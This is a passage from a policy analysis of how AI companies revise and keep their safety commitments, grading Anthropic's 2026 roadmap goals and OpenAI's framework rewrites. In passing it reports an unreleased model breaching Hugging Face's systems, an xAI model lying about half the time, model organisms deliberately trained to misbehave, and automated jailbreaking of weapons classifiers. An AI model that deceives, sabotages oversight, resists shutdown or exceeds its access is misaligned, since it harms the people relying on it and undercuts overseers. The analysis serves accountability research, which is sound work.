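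The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. There are innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. But Anthropic cited no new discovery, and its reasons would have been just as good on 31 March, when it revised the same policy without changing the footnote.

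### Changes without reasons

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the versions line by line. They found that each company had made some commitments vaguer without clearly justifying the changes.

Google DeepMind gave "2x" only as an example, introduced by "e.g.", but outsiders could still compare a measurement with it. The fixed years mattered as much as the multiple, because a baseline of "historical rates" can rise as progress speeds up. Suppose AI research ran at a steady pace from 2020 to 2024 and then 1.5 times as fast in 2025 and 2026. The average over all seven years is about 1.14 times the original pace, so doubling that average would require about 2.29 times the 2020–2024 pace. Google DeepMind may have dropped the number because it was hard to measure, and Anthropic later had trouble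 with a similar threshold. If difficulty of measurement was the reason, Google DeepMind could have said so when it made the change.

The new version also merged two cyberattack thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one without them. The old version named three internal councils that might oversee the framework, but the new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider who wants to know who approved a decision no longer has a named body to ask about.

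xAI weakened its commitments mostly by changing the verbs, as with the duty to shut down a dangerous system. In February 2025 it committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, a different and much easier task.

xAI has a defence, since its February document was a draft and applied only to future models. On that view it withdrew nothing, and companies ought to be able to improve their drafts. But if a company wants a draft to count toward a deadline, as xAI's might have counted toward the one at the French summit in February 2025, it should have to account for changes to the draft too.

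Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can simplify its public text while tightening what it does in private, and that some changes probably reflect the discovery that a commitment was badly calibrated. But they object that, without a log and reasons, outsiders can't tell such changes from weakening. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which gave up far more but came with a long public explanation.

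### OpenAI's two rewrites

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), this was the first change since the framework's introduction in December 2023. OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, and would decide only whether a danger was "high" or "critical". It also added research categories, such as whether a model can hide its abilities, replicate itself or prevent people from shutting it down.

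Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped its earlier commitment not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. OpenAI also no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk, and it had added an exception based on what competitors do.

OpenAI put the revision on record by giving its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) a version number and a date, and by announcing it the same day. But the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), opens with promises of "a sharper focus", "stronger requirements" and "clearer operational guidance". Someone who stopped there would think everything had improved. A redline avoids this by marking deletions as well as additions, whether or not the company considers them improvements.

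Much had in fact improved. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent comparison of the two versions, finds the new one more sensibly organised and much better on the risk that a misaligned model causes harm inside the company. It also finds that the sections on safeguards generally say nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A ceiling on risk had given way to a judgement about safeguards. (OpenAI assigned the old ratings itself, so the ceiling was never as hard as it sounds.)

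The second rewrite began under more pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks. On 18 August, less than three months later, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability, and that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

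OpenAI's planned revision looks more like learning than retreat. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was tightening its models' network access and permissions, and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI also said a revision was coming before it had a new text to show, which is more warning than Anthropic gave about its footnote.

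But OpenAI's announcement raises the question of which version applies to Astra. If a company tests a model, finds that it may have crossed a threshold and then rewrites the threshold, it could judge the model by rules it wrote after seeing the results. OpenAI may not be planning to do this, but a framework should rule it out.

### Telling learning from retreat

Companies need to revise their frameworks because some early commitments turn out to be wrong. In 2023, Anthropic decided that a model would need level 3 protections if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to surviving and replicating without human help. A year later, it concluded that a model with those abilities wouldn't need those protections. Anthropic admitted that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the danger was. From then on, a model that reached the threshold would prompt more testing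 and faster preparation but wouldn't automatically need the stricter safeguards.

If Anthropic could not have corrected this, it would have spent money and attention guarding models that didn't need it. A ban on revision would also make first drafts worse, because a company that can never fix a mistake will avoid writing anything specific enough to be wrong.

Four questions help to separate this kind of change from a retreat:

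- Did the company give a reason, and does the reason include something it didn't know when it made the promise?
- How close was the change to the release of a model that the old text would have covered?
- Did the change make the duty weaker or stronger?
- Was the old duty about to bind?

Whether a change weakens or strengthens a commitment is the least useful of these questions on its own. Anthropic weakened its policy when it dropped the replication threshold, and was probably right to. The last question, about timing, seems the most informative. A company gains little by dropping a duty years before it could matter, but if it drops one eight days before a launch, the change may be what allowed the launch to go ahead.

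Even so, a company that changes a commitment shortly before a deadline may be acting in good faith. Staff often discover that a requirement is pointless or impossible only when they try to meet it, which tends to be shortly before it takes effect. The footnote on insiders does badly on all four questions, but it could still have been an honest correction. A company whose change scores badly should have to explain it in more detail, including whether the company met the old standard on the day it made the change.

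### Clauses for changing the text

Most frameworks could adopt something like this:

> The company will publish every change to this framework with a redline and a dated reason. If it rewrites the whole framework, it will also list every old commitment and state whether it has kept, changed or withdrawn it. A change that removes, narrows or delays any duty takes effect 60 days after publication. Any other change takes effect immediately. The version in force when a trigger occurs governs the company's response to that trigger, even if the company later changes the framework. For a safeguard that has to stay in place, that version governs for 12 months. The company will keep a permanent public log of changed and withdrawn commitments, with the old wording, the dates, and a signed statement of whether the duty had already fallen due. These rules also apply to changes to these rules.

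The first clause includes a list because a redline of a complete rewrite is just a page of crossed-out text followed by a page of new text. Anthropic's site has no redline for version 3.0, and one would not have been very useful.

The notice period in the second clause stops a company from dropping a duty when it sees a trigger coming, and the version rule in the third stops it from dropping the duty after the trigger occurs. Neither works well alone. Without a notice period, for example, a company could change the text the day before it finished testing a model. The 12-month limit is a compromise, since a company can't run a different security system for every model it has ever released.

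Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would pause training if a model triggered a test and the necessary safeguards weren't ready. If it then decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one as quickly as it liked, but it had to publish the change before it resumed training.

The fifth clause is needed because revision rules change too. In 2025 Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". By version 3.4, it promised to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date", and the changelog has no specific entry for the difference. The change mattered little, because "before" could have meant an hour before. But a company could remove a 60-day notice period in the same way unless the period also applies to changes to itself. Anthropic's promise to keep the text on its website covers only the current version. It keeps the old versions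 there too, and a drafter should make that a duty.

A safeguard might turn out to do harm, for instance by blocking doctors during an outbreak, and the notice period would keep it running for 60 days. A waiver clause can deal with this. People will also disagree about whether a change weakens a duty, particularly when it tightens one part and loosens another. Under the second clause, such a change has to wait, but the company can publish the stricter part separately and apply it at once.

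### The insider footnote under these clauses

If Anthropic had adopted these clauses before 2025, the new footnote it published on 14 May would have taken effect on 13 July. Opus 4 came out on 22 May, so the old footnote would have governed the model's security for the next 12 months.

Anthropic can then release the model on time if its controls already meet the old standard. If they don't, it can use interim measures that give the same assurance, which its policy already allowed, or obtain a public waiver. It could also delay the finding that Opus 4 needs level 3 security until the new footnote is in force, but then it would have to delay the release by 52 days. That would be expensive, and if Anthropic was right about insiders, it would have added very little safety.

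The company could have avoided most of the delay by considering insiders sooner. If it had included the change in version 2.1 on 31 March, the new footnote would have taken effect on 30 May, eight days after the actual release. A notice period mainly delays companies that find out late what their own commitments require.

The log entry would have been short:

A record of the change to insider controls at security level 3 would quote the old wording, controls against "most insider risk", and the new wording, controls against "basic insider risk". It would include the date the change was published, 14 May 2025, and the date it took effect, 13 July 2025. It would give the reason for the change, which is that theft by insiders adds little to the risks at this level. It would also include a yes or no answer on whether the old duty had already fallen due and, if so, another on whether Anthropic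 met it. The Responsible Scaling Officer would sign the record.

The two yes-or-no answers would have done more than the rest of the entry to settle the suspicion about timing. If Anthropic had met the old standard, the change was routine and its critics could have moved on. Otherwise, everyone would have known that the duty had ended without being met.

Anthropic might object that publishing a "no" would show thieves where its security is weak. That is a fair worry in general, and a company could give the answer to an outside reviewer first and publish it after fixing the problem. The objection is weaker here because Anthropic had already disclosed, in the new footnote, which insiders it did not plan to stop.

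## Grading goals at their due dates: Anthropic's roadmap in 2026

Anthropic publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap with a dated log of changes and an archive of old wordings, which is much of what a good revision clause would require. By the end of October 2026 it had closed seven goals and graded them itself, so an outsider can grade the same goals from the original text and see where the grades differ.

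### What Anthropic owes its readers

The roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, policy, and alignment, which here means keeping models from causing harm of their own accord. Its entries are public goals, so Anthropic doesn't break a promise if it misses one.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows the company to miss a roadmap goal but requires it to disclose the miss. Anthropic commits to maintain the roadmap, report whether it achieves each goal, and set new goals when it achieves existing ones. Its Risk Reports must also cover changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet.

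The policy sets no deadline for the updates themselves, but the Risk Reports provide a rough one. The August report came out before the September and October goals fell due, so those goals belong in the next report, which on the natural reading is due by 14 February 2027.

Anthropic redacts details from the public roadmap that could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full version, so they can check a public grade against it, but none of them has the job of publishing their own grade.

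Anthropic promises to strive not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it, but it can lower a goal because its understanding of the risk has changed. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic to tell them which reason applied.

### Twelve goals

Mowshowitz found the roadmap mostly very high level, with some good details. Whether a goal can be graded clearly depends mostly on those details. Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026, added two specific security projects in April, and set two policy goals in October. The table draws on Anthropic's current roadmap and its archive, *Previous goals*. An asterisk marks a verdict that relies on Anthropic's word because outsiders can't inspect the deliverable.

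| Goal, with key wording | Target date | Logged changes | Anthropic's grade | Verdict on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch security research: "selected and begun 1-3 project(s)" | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed by 2 April | Undetermined: kept or one day late |
| Data retention: "a comprehensive internal report", then a new goal or a decision not to set one | 1 April 2026, then six weeks after the report | None | Completed | Both parts kept* |
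| Security prototype, phase 1: "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September on 5 May | "Broadly achieved" | First date withdrawn; inventory kept*; analysis undetermined |
| Provable inference: "develop a prototype" | 30 September 2026 | Renamed on 19 October | Broadly achieved "in full" | Kept* |
| Roadmap for policymakers: "a set of ambitious policy proposals" | 1 July 2026 | None | Fulfilled | Kept |
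| Upholding Claude's Constitution: several parts | 1 October 2026 | Clock start changed on 10 July; retired on 19 October | Done in part | Differs by part |
| Red-teaming: match or exceed "all of our bug bounty participants" | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October | Kept* for biology; chemistry unclear |
| Stronger security: "a strong majority" of listed improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Open | Not due |
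| Attack investigations "with minimal or no human involvement" | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Not due |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Not due |
| Proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Not due |
| Pace of AI: a proposal or "an explanation of why we decided not to" | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Not due |

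Anthropic hasn't graded any goal as missed. An outsider can't establish a clear miss either, although one part of the Constitution goal comes close.

### Early work that looks late

Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no record of how they use its models. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's data retention goal was to write an internal report on how better rules could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on 29 March, three days before the target date, and sent it to its leadership.

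It then had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It announced on 5 May that it wouldn't, on the grounds that it was already running a major project on data retention for certain future models and didn't need another dated goal to push it along. That was in time on any count. (Anthropic gave the last day as 11 May, although six weeks from 29 March is 10 May. If it had used all the time it thought it had, a strict grader would have called the announcement a day late.)

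Neither task required Anthropic to reach a particular conclusion, so this form suits a question nobody has answered yet. A company can promise to decide by a certain date and publish the decision. The weakness is that the public may then hear nothing more about the subject. Anthropic said it would publish material explaining its thinking on data retention, but gave no date.

In the summary of the goal, Anthropic said it would complete the analysis and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it", but the details underneath allowed it to set none. The specific text should prevail over the summary, but Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by including the option in both.

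The archive lists the goal as "Completed May 5, 2026" beside a target date of 1 April. Someone who read only those two dates would think the report was 34 days late.

The policymaker goal has the same problem. On 8 July, a week after the target date, Anthropic recorded that it considered its Advanced AI Framework to fulfil the goal. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered the framework on 10 June, so Anthropic was at least three weeks early. A log needs separate dates for when the company finished the work, graded it and removed the goal from the page. The entry for the red-teaming goal is much easier to follow because it gives two of these dates, completion on 6 October and removal on 19 October.

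The target date for launching the security projects was 1 April, and Anthropic wrote that it had completed the goal "by April 2nd". A one-day delay would matter little, but without the actual completion date, readers can't tell whether Anthropic met the deadline.

The policy framework's content is also open to some argument. Anthropic had promised "ambitious" proposals to manage the industry's risks "globally". Anthropic (2026) addresses the framework to governments in general, but The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes proposals with a strong US focus, including the conditions under which Congress should override state laws. The proposals are fairly specific. For example, developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months.

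"Kept" still seems right, because the promise was to develop and share proposals, and anyone can read them. A critic who thinks a global plan should say more about other countries has a reasonable complaint about its quality. That complaint would affect the verdict only if Anthropic had listed the plan's topics in February.

### The prototype that moved to September

One of the two security projects was a small-scale trial of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The first phase was due on 15 May. Ten days earlier, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September, adding 138 days to a phase it had originally expected to finish in 43.

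Anthropic said it wanted the staff and resources for its broader programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. That may well be right. The new date was also consistent with the February goal, in which Anthropic expected each project to produce a working answer within six months of starting. But it is hard to judge the move by the promise not to weaken goals. Anthropic had chosen to do other work first, which isn't the same as being unable to execute, but a company short of security engineers could truthfully describe its position either way.

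The May date counts as "withdrawn before it fell due" because Anthropic announced the change before the deadline, gave a reason, and kept the old date on record. Under a 60-day notice clause, the extension would not have taken effect until 4 July, and Anthropic would have missed the original date. That would be harsh, because a company should be able to reschedule a public goal when something more urgent comes up.

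After the May update, the roadmap page listed the new target date as "September 15, 2026 and September 30, 2026", although the log entry gave only 30 September. Anthropic corrected the page on 29 July and logged the correction as a typo. That explanation was believable because the log had contained the right date from the start. If Anthropic had discovered the mistake on 16 September, the correction would have looked like a second extension.

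On 19 October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments and begun putting the controls it identified into production, but it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". Anthropic was admitting a shortfall in the project as a whole, but not in the first phase, because only an inventory of needed components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines were due on 30 September.

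Anthropic reported that it had created the inventory but didn't mention a finished analysis. It may have had everything it needed for one, since it had explored which systems would take longest to change and was running work in the prototypes to see how much they would reduce productivity. An outsider can accept the inventory on Anthropic's word but must grade the analysis as undetermined. Anthropic was also supposed to decide on next steps within two weeks of finishing. It described those steps on 19 October but didn't say when it had decided on them.

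"Broadly achieved" is a poor grade for deliverables like these, because an inventory or an analysis either exists or doesn't. It would have reflected better on Anthropic to mark each of the two items yes or no and describe the prototypes separately as extra work.

The other project was a way to check that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so that nobody could secretly swap in an altered model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live systems, and reported that part of this work had already caught one harmless glitch. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes the technique as "provably" signing outputs, but in October the company renamed it from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thought the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The goal was only to build a prototype, so "kept" is a fair grade. Outsiders can also examine a post on the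 company's progress, which is linked from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

### The Constitution goal, part by part

Claude's Constitution sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic's goal was to check more systematically, by 1 October 2026, that training follows it. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. That was 18 days after the due date, so it doesn't count as a withdrawal, and each part of the goal still needs to be graded as of 1 October.

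| Part | Anthropic's account in October | Verdict for 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution in step with the one used in training | "Up to date and public" | Kept* under the July wording; undetermined under February's |
| Run an oversight process on a representative sample of training data | Ran it at first, then stopped running it routinely | Undetermined |
| Assess alignment using interpretability as well as other methods | Interpretability evidence in all recent system cards | Kept |
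| "Thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments" | Did so less extensively than intended | Undetermined, probably missed |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident about the interpretability part of the alignment assessments and highly confident about the rest. It then delivered the interpretability part but fell short on red-teaming.

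The word "thoroughly" made this part of the goal hard to grade. Red-teaming an alignment argument means trying to show that it could be wrong. Anthropic does this partly with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can see whether the usual tests catch them. In February, Anthropic wrote that it had done "several limited red-teaming exercises" and would need more to qualify as thorough, but it didn't say how much more. The Anthropic Risk Report from August has a section on experience with deliberately adversarial training, so the company clearly did some of the work. By October, it had done less than it intended when it wrote the goal. If "thoroughly" meant what Anthropic intended, it missed this part. But it could reply that it had intended to do more than "thoroughly" required, and no text defines the word precisely enough to rule that out.

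Anthropic could have prevented this by committing to a number. For example, it could have promised to run its assessment on at least six model organisms built by a separate team, without telling the assessors what was wrong with the models, and to publish how many they caught. Everyone would then know whether it had run the exercise, and the number caught would be some evidence of how well the method works. Six is arbitrary, though, and a company could build six models with problems that are easy to find.

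A different question is whether Anthropic had promised to run the oversight process once or to keep running it. Anthropic wrote that it would "run an oversight process" over a sample, and it did. But the summary calls for a "systematic" process, and the goal was meant to make existing checks more complete. Anthropic stopped running the process routinely because the process found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching. A later run on another sample again flagged nothing.

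That is a good reason to stop if the process works, but the same thing would happen if the process couldn't detect violations. Anthropic's log entry doesn't show which was the case. Anthropic could check by planting a few known violations in the sample and counting how many the process flagged. The verdict depends on whether the process was still running on 1 October, and an outsider can't tell because Anthropic didn't record when it stopped.

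### When the 90 days begin

In February Anthropic promised to update the public Constitution "within 90 days of relevant internal updates". On 10 July it changed the rule so that the 90 days begin when a model trained on the updated text is deployed, inside or outside the company. It described this change as a clarification.

The change can move the deadline by months. Suppose Anthropic revised the internal text on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 July. The public text would be due on 30 May under the February wording and on 29 September under the July wording. If Anthropic never deployed the model, the text would never be due under the July wording.

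The new wording weakens the duty because the clock starts later, and Anthropic gave no reason for the change in the log. There is still a decent case for it. Staff may edit an internal draft every week, and a draft that never shapes a model in use matters less to the public. A deployment is also a clearer event than a "relevant" update, at least when customers can see it.

The July change also makes it unclear whether Anthropic had met the old duty. Any relevant internal update that Anthropic made between 19 February and 11 April should have been public by 10 July. If there was one and Anthropic hadn't published it, the company had already missed a deadline when it changed the rule. There may have been no such update, in which case one sentence in the log saying so would have been enough to show that no deadline was missed.

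When Anthropic retired the goal, it kept the July rule but softened the wording from "we will" to "plan to continue" following it "at a minimum". The rule now has no due date on which it can be graded.

### Combining the parts

A company can be confident about each part of a goal and still be more likely than not to miss the goal as a whole. If it is 80% sure of delivering each of four parts, and the parts are independent, its chance of delivering all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

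The grader should first split the text wherever it requires a separate act or document, and give each piece its own due date and verdict. If the company hasn't provided a rule for combining them, the overall verdict should be the first of these that applies:

1. Missed, if the company missed any part.
2. Undetermined, if the evidence leaves any part open.
3. Withdrawn, if the company dropped any part before it fell due.
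4. Late, if it delivered everything but at least one part was late.
5. Kept, if it delivered every part on time.

"Undetermined" comes second because a part of a goal that nobody can grade might turn out to be a miss. Under this rule, the Constitution goal is undetermined overall, and it would become a miss if Anthropic confirmed that its red-teaming hadn't been thorough.

The rule is strict, since one trivial failure can make a large and mostly successful piece of work count as missed. A company might respond by putting less in its goals. The grader should therefore always publish a verdict on each part too, and a drafter can mark in advance which parts are essential. Averaging the verdicts would be worse, because two parts kept out of four might be reported as "50% achieved", which doesn't show whether the important half was done.

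### Twenty-four comparisons

A goal is easier to grade when the company names a specific benchmark, as Anthropic did for red-teaming. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate filters that watch a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Through a bug bounty, it pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past these protections. The goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty participants combined, and to assess this in a report by 1 January 2027.

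Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison covered 8 questions for each of 3 generations of classifier, or 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic dates completion of the goal to 6 October, 87 days early.

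The margin is unlikely to be luck. The 24 results aren't independent, since an attack that works on one classifier often works on the next, so it is safer to count them as 8 comparisons. A system only as good as the best human would beat that human on all 8 about once in 256 attempts.

There are still some gaps between the result and the goal:

- The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes the test as one of its biological weapons classifiers. If these don't cover chemistry too, Anthropic dropped that part before its due date.
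- The best human submission measures the strongest single attack. The goal was to compare the findings "in aggregate", and a crowd that found thirty different weaknesses might teach the company more than a system that found one better one.
- Anthropic hasn't said whether the system learned from earlier human submissions, which would give it a head start.
- Outsiders have a paragraph of results. Anthropic plans to publish a longer post, but gave no date.

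None of these is a strong reason to doubt the main finding, and readers can identify them only because Anthropic stated the test beforehand and reported the counts. For the Constitution goal, readers have too little information to raise similar doubts.

### "A strong majority" by July 2027

Anthropic's largest security goal will be harder to grade. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. With 20 items on the list, 11 would be a majority, but some people would call 13 a strong majority and others would require 16.

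The list can also change. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres and for platform security, because it was building more data centres and running more of its own hardware. Those are good additions. But if a company has finished 14 of 20 items and adds 5 new ones, its score falls from 70% to 56% without any loss of security. It could also raise its score artificially by adding easy items. The company should report the original list and the additions separately.

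A more basic problem is that the goal measures the proportion of items completed, although Anthropic introduces it by observing that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". If so, the items left undone matter more, because an attacker needs only one of them. A better goal would name the few improvements that Anthropic must complete and require, say, at least 80% of the rest. If the list is too sensitive to publish, Anthropic could publish the number of items in each group and have someone outside the security team confirm the count.

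Fixed dates have their own limitation, because AI capabilities can arrive before the safety goals meant to precede them are due. Anthropic's roadmap says its AI systems might be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, including automated attack investigations and the "eyes on everything" records. On 10 November 2026, it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later, those two goals were still open, with target dates of 1 January 2027.

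Anthropic can answer that its November finding rested partly on future models, so the point it had in mind may not have arrived. "Most" also allows for a few unfinished goals, and this was only an expectation, so there was no promise to break. But a calendar date alone can't ensure that a safeguard is ready before a capability arrives, so the due date should be the earlier of a fixed day and the day the company finds that it has reached the threshold.

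### What the log leaves to trust

Anthropic disclosed several shortfalls that outsiders had little chance of discovering, including the neglected physical controls and the oversight process it had stopped. This is decent evidence of good faith, since a company trying to look good could have just written "completed".

Anthropic still chooses when to grade its goals. Three were due on 30 September or 1 October, and it published grades for all three on 19 October, along with changes to the rest of the roadmap. For more than two weeks, readers couldn't tell whether the company had finished them, was late or had dropped them. It could easily fix this by promising to publish a grade within seven days of each target date, even if the grade is "not yet done".

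Anthropic also uses different terms from one goal to the next. "Completed", "broadly achieved", "fulfil" and "retired" don't form a scale, and readers have to infer what happened to the work behind a "retired" goal because the word describes only what happened to the goal. Anthropic could use fixed verdicts and still add as much explanation as it likes.

Anthropic took 103 days to replace the policymaker goal after closing it on 8 July. Its policy requires the company to set new goals when it achieves old ones but doesn't specify how soon.

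### The goal due on 15 December

One of the replacements is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators with deep access to AI companies. Anthropic set this goal on 19 October, four days after *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The proposal must cover how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence. As of 24 November, Anthropic had logged no progress on it.

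At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that overlaps with the goal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators and measures to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic might count the essay toward this goal, as it counted the Advanced AI Framework toward the last one. But Amodei published it on a personal website and calls it "an early outline", so Anthropic may well be preparing a fuller proposal.

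A grader can avoid a dispute by deciding on the test before the due date. Anthropic didn't specify a time zone, so the deadline should be when 15 December has ended everywhere, which is noon UTC on 16 December.

- If Anthropic has by then published a proposal covering all three topics, or has publicly adopted the essay and the essay covers them, the verdict is "kept".
- If Anthropic moves or drops the goal before the deadline, the verdict is "withdrawn before it fell due".
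- If neither has happened, the verdict is "missed", and it becomes "late" on the day a full proposal appears.
- If Anthropic adopts the essay only after the deadline, and the essay covers all three topics, the verdict is "kept" with a note that the company graded it late. The public had the document in time, even if nobody had told them it was the deliverable.

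## Checking commitments from the public record

Anthropic's roadmap at least includes a dated log. Most AI companies publish nothing like it, so outsiders have to keep track of what each company promised and look for the result. Corporate climate targets are an example of what can happen when no one tracks commitments this way.

### Targets that disappeared

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced what happened to 1,041 firms' targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the firms' own filings with CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures, and included only long-term targets that covered most of a firm's emissions.

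| Outcome | Firms | Share | Firms whose outcome made the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the firm had set it in an earlier year and had not disclosed the result by 2021. For example, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when the year arrived, but contained new targets for 2025 and 2045.

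Some of these firms had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, which is not objectionable. But for firms that had promised an absolute cut, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from reported emissions, and 63% of them would have missed their targets. If the same proportion held for all 320, there were about 200 hidden misses in addition to the 88 open ones, and the true failure rate was about 28%. The pandemic doesn't explain much of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

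Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. Twelve firms issued a press release about their result, and all of them had met their targets and got news coverage. In the sample as a whole, missing a target had no detectable effect on share prices or environmental ratings, although announcing one had improved a firm's ratings.

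AI companies are probably less able to miss a commitment unnoticed than companies with climate targets. There are far fewer of them, and reporters follow them closely (one noticed xAI's missed date within three days). In the climate data, firms that got more coverage on emissions had fewer disappearing targets, though this is only a correlation. But AI commitments are harder to check, because "appropriate" safeguards are much harder to measure than tonnes of carbon, and AI companies don't file their promises in one database.

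### Six steps for an outsider

One person with a spreadsheet can follow most of the important commitments:

1. Save the text on the day it appears, in a public web archive as well as on your own computer. AGORA collected its copy of the Seoul commitments four months after the announcement, so that copy can't show whether anyone edited the text in between. Open Terms Archive logs changes to companies' terms of service and privacy policies, and caught OpenAI delaying the start of some new terms in 2023. Safety frameworks could use the same treatment.
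2. Extract each duty into its own row, with who must act, what they must produce, and the date or trigger.
3. List the public evidence that would show the duty kept, and the evidence that would show it missed. Do this before the due date, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the company happened to publish. If no public evidence could settle the matter, write that down now.
4. Set a reminder for the day after the due date. For a duty with a trigger, set up an alert for the trigger, such as a new model release.
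5. Ask the company, in writing, a question it can answer with yes or no, and give it a date to reply by. Ask again if the answer is incomplete. Google mentioned its extra safety tests of Deep Think only when the Midas Project followed up.
6. Publish a dated verdict with the saved text, the evidence, the company's reply and your reasons. Readers can then correct you. Gallagher, for example, credits an xAI model with an "honesty rate" of 49%, but presumably means that it lied 49% of the time.

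A company's failure to reply is worth recording, but it isn't evidence of a miss. The company may just ignore emails from strangers.

The last step is hardest when people agree on the facts but disagree about what the commitment's wording means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

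OpenAI replied that this reading of the framework was wrong, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model can also act autonomously over long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

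A grader should publish the verdict under each reading. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI missed the commitment on the day of release. If OpenAI is right, the verdict is undetermined, because the duty depends on an ability that OpenAI can't reliably measure. The Midas Project seems to have the stronger case, because OpenAI put its clarification in the safety report released with the model, which is too late to be good evidence of what the framework meant before then.

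### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check one set of promises across many companies. They used thirty yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each commitment, that kept the commitments' own words. For example, the two indicators for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws were whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for this, and whether its existing bug bounty covered its AI systems.

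Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the rest of the scores by discussion. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

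| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Palantir | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

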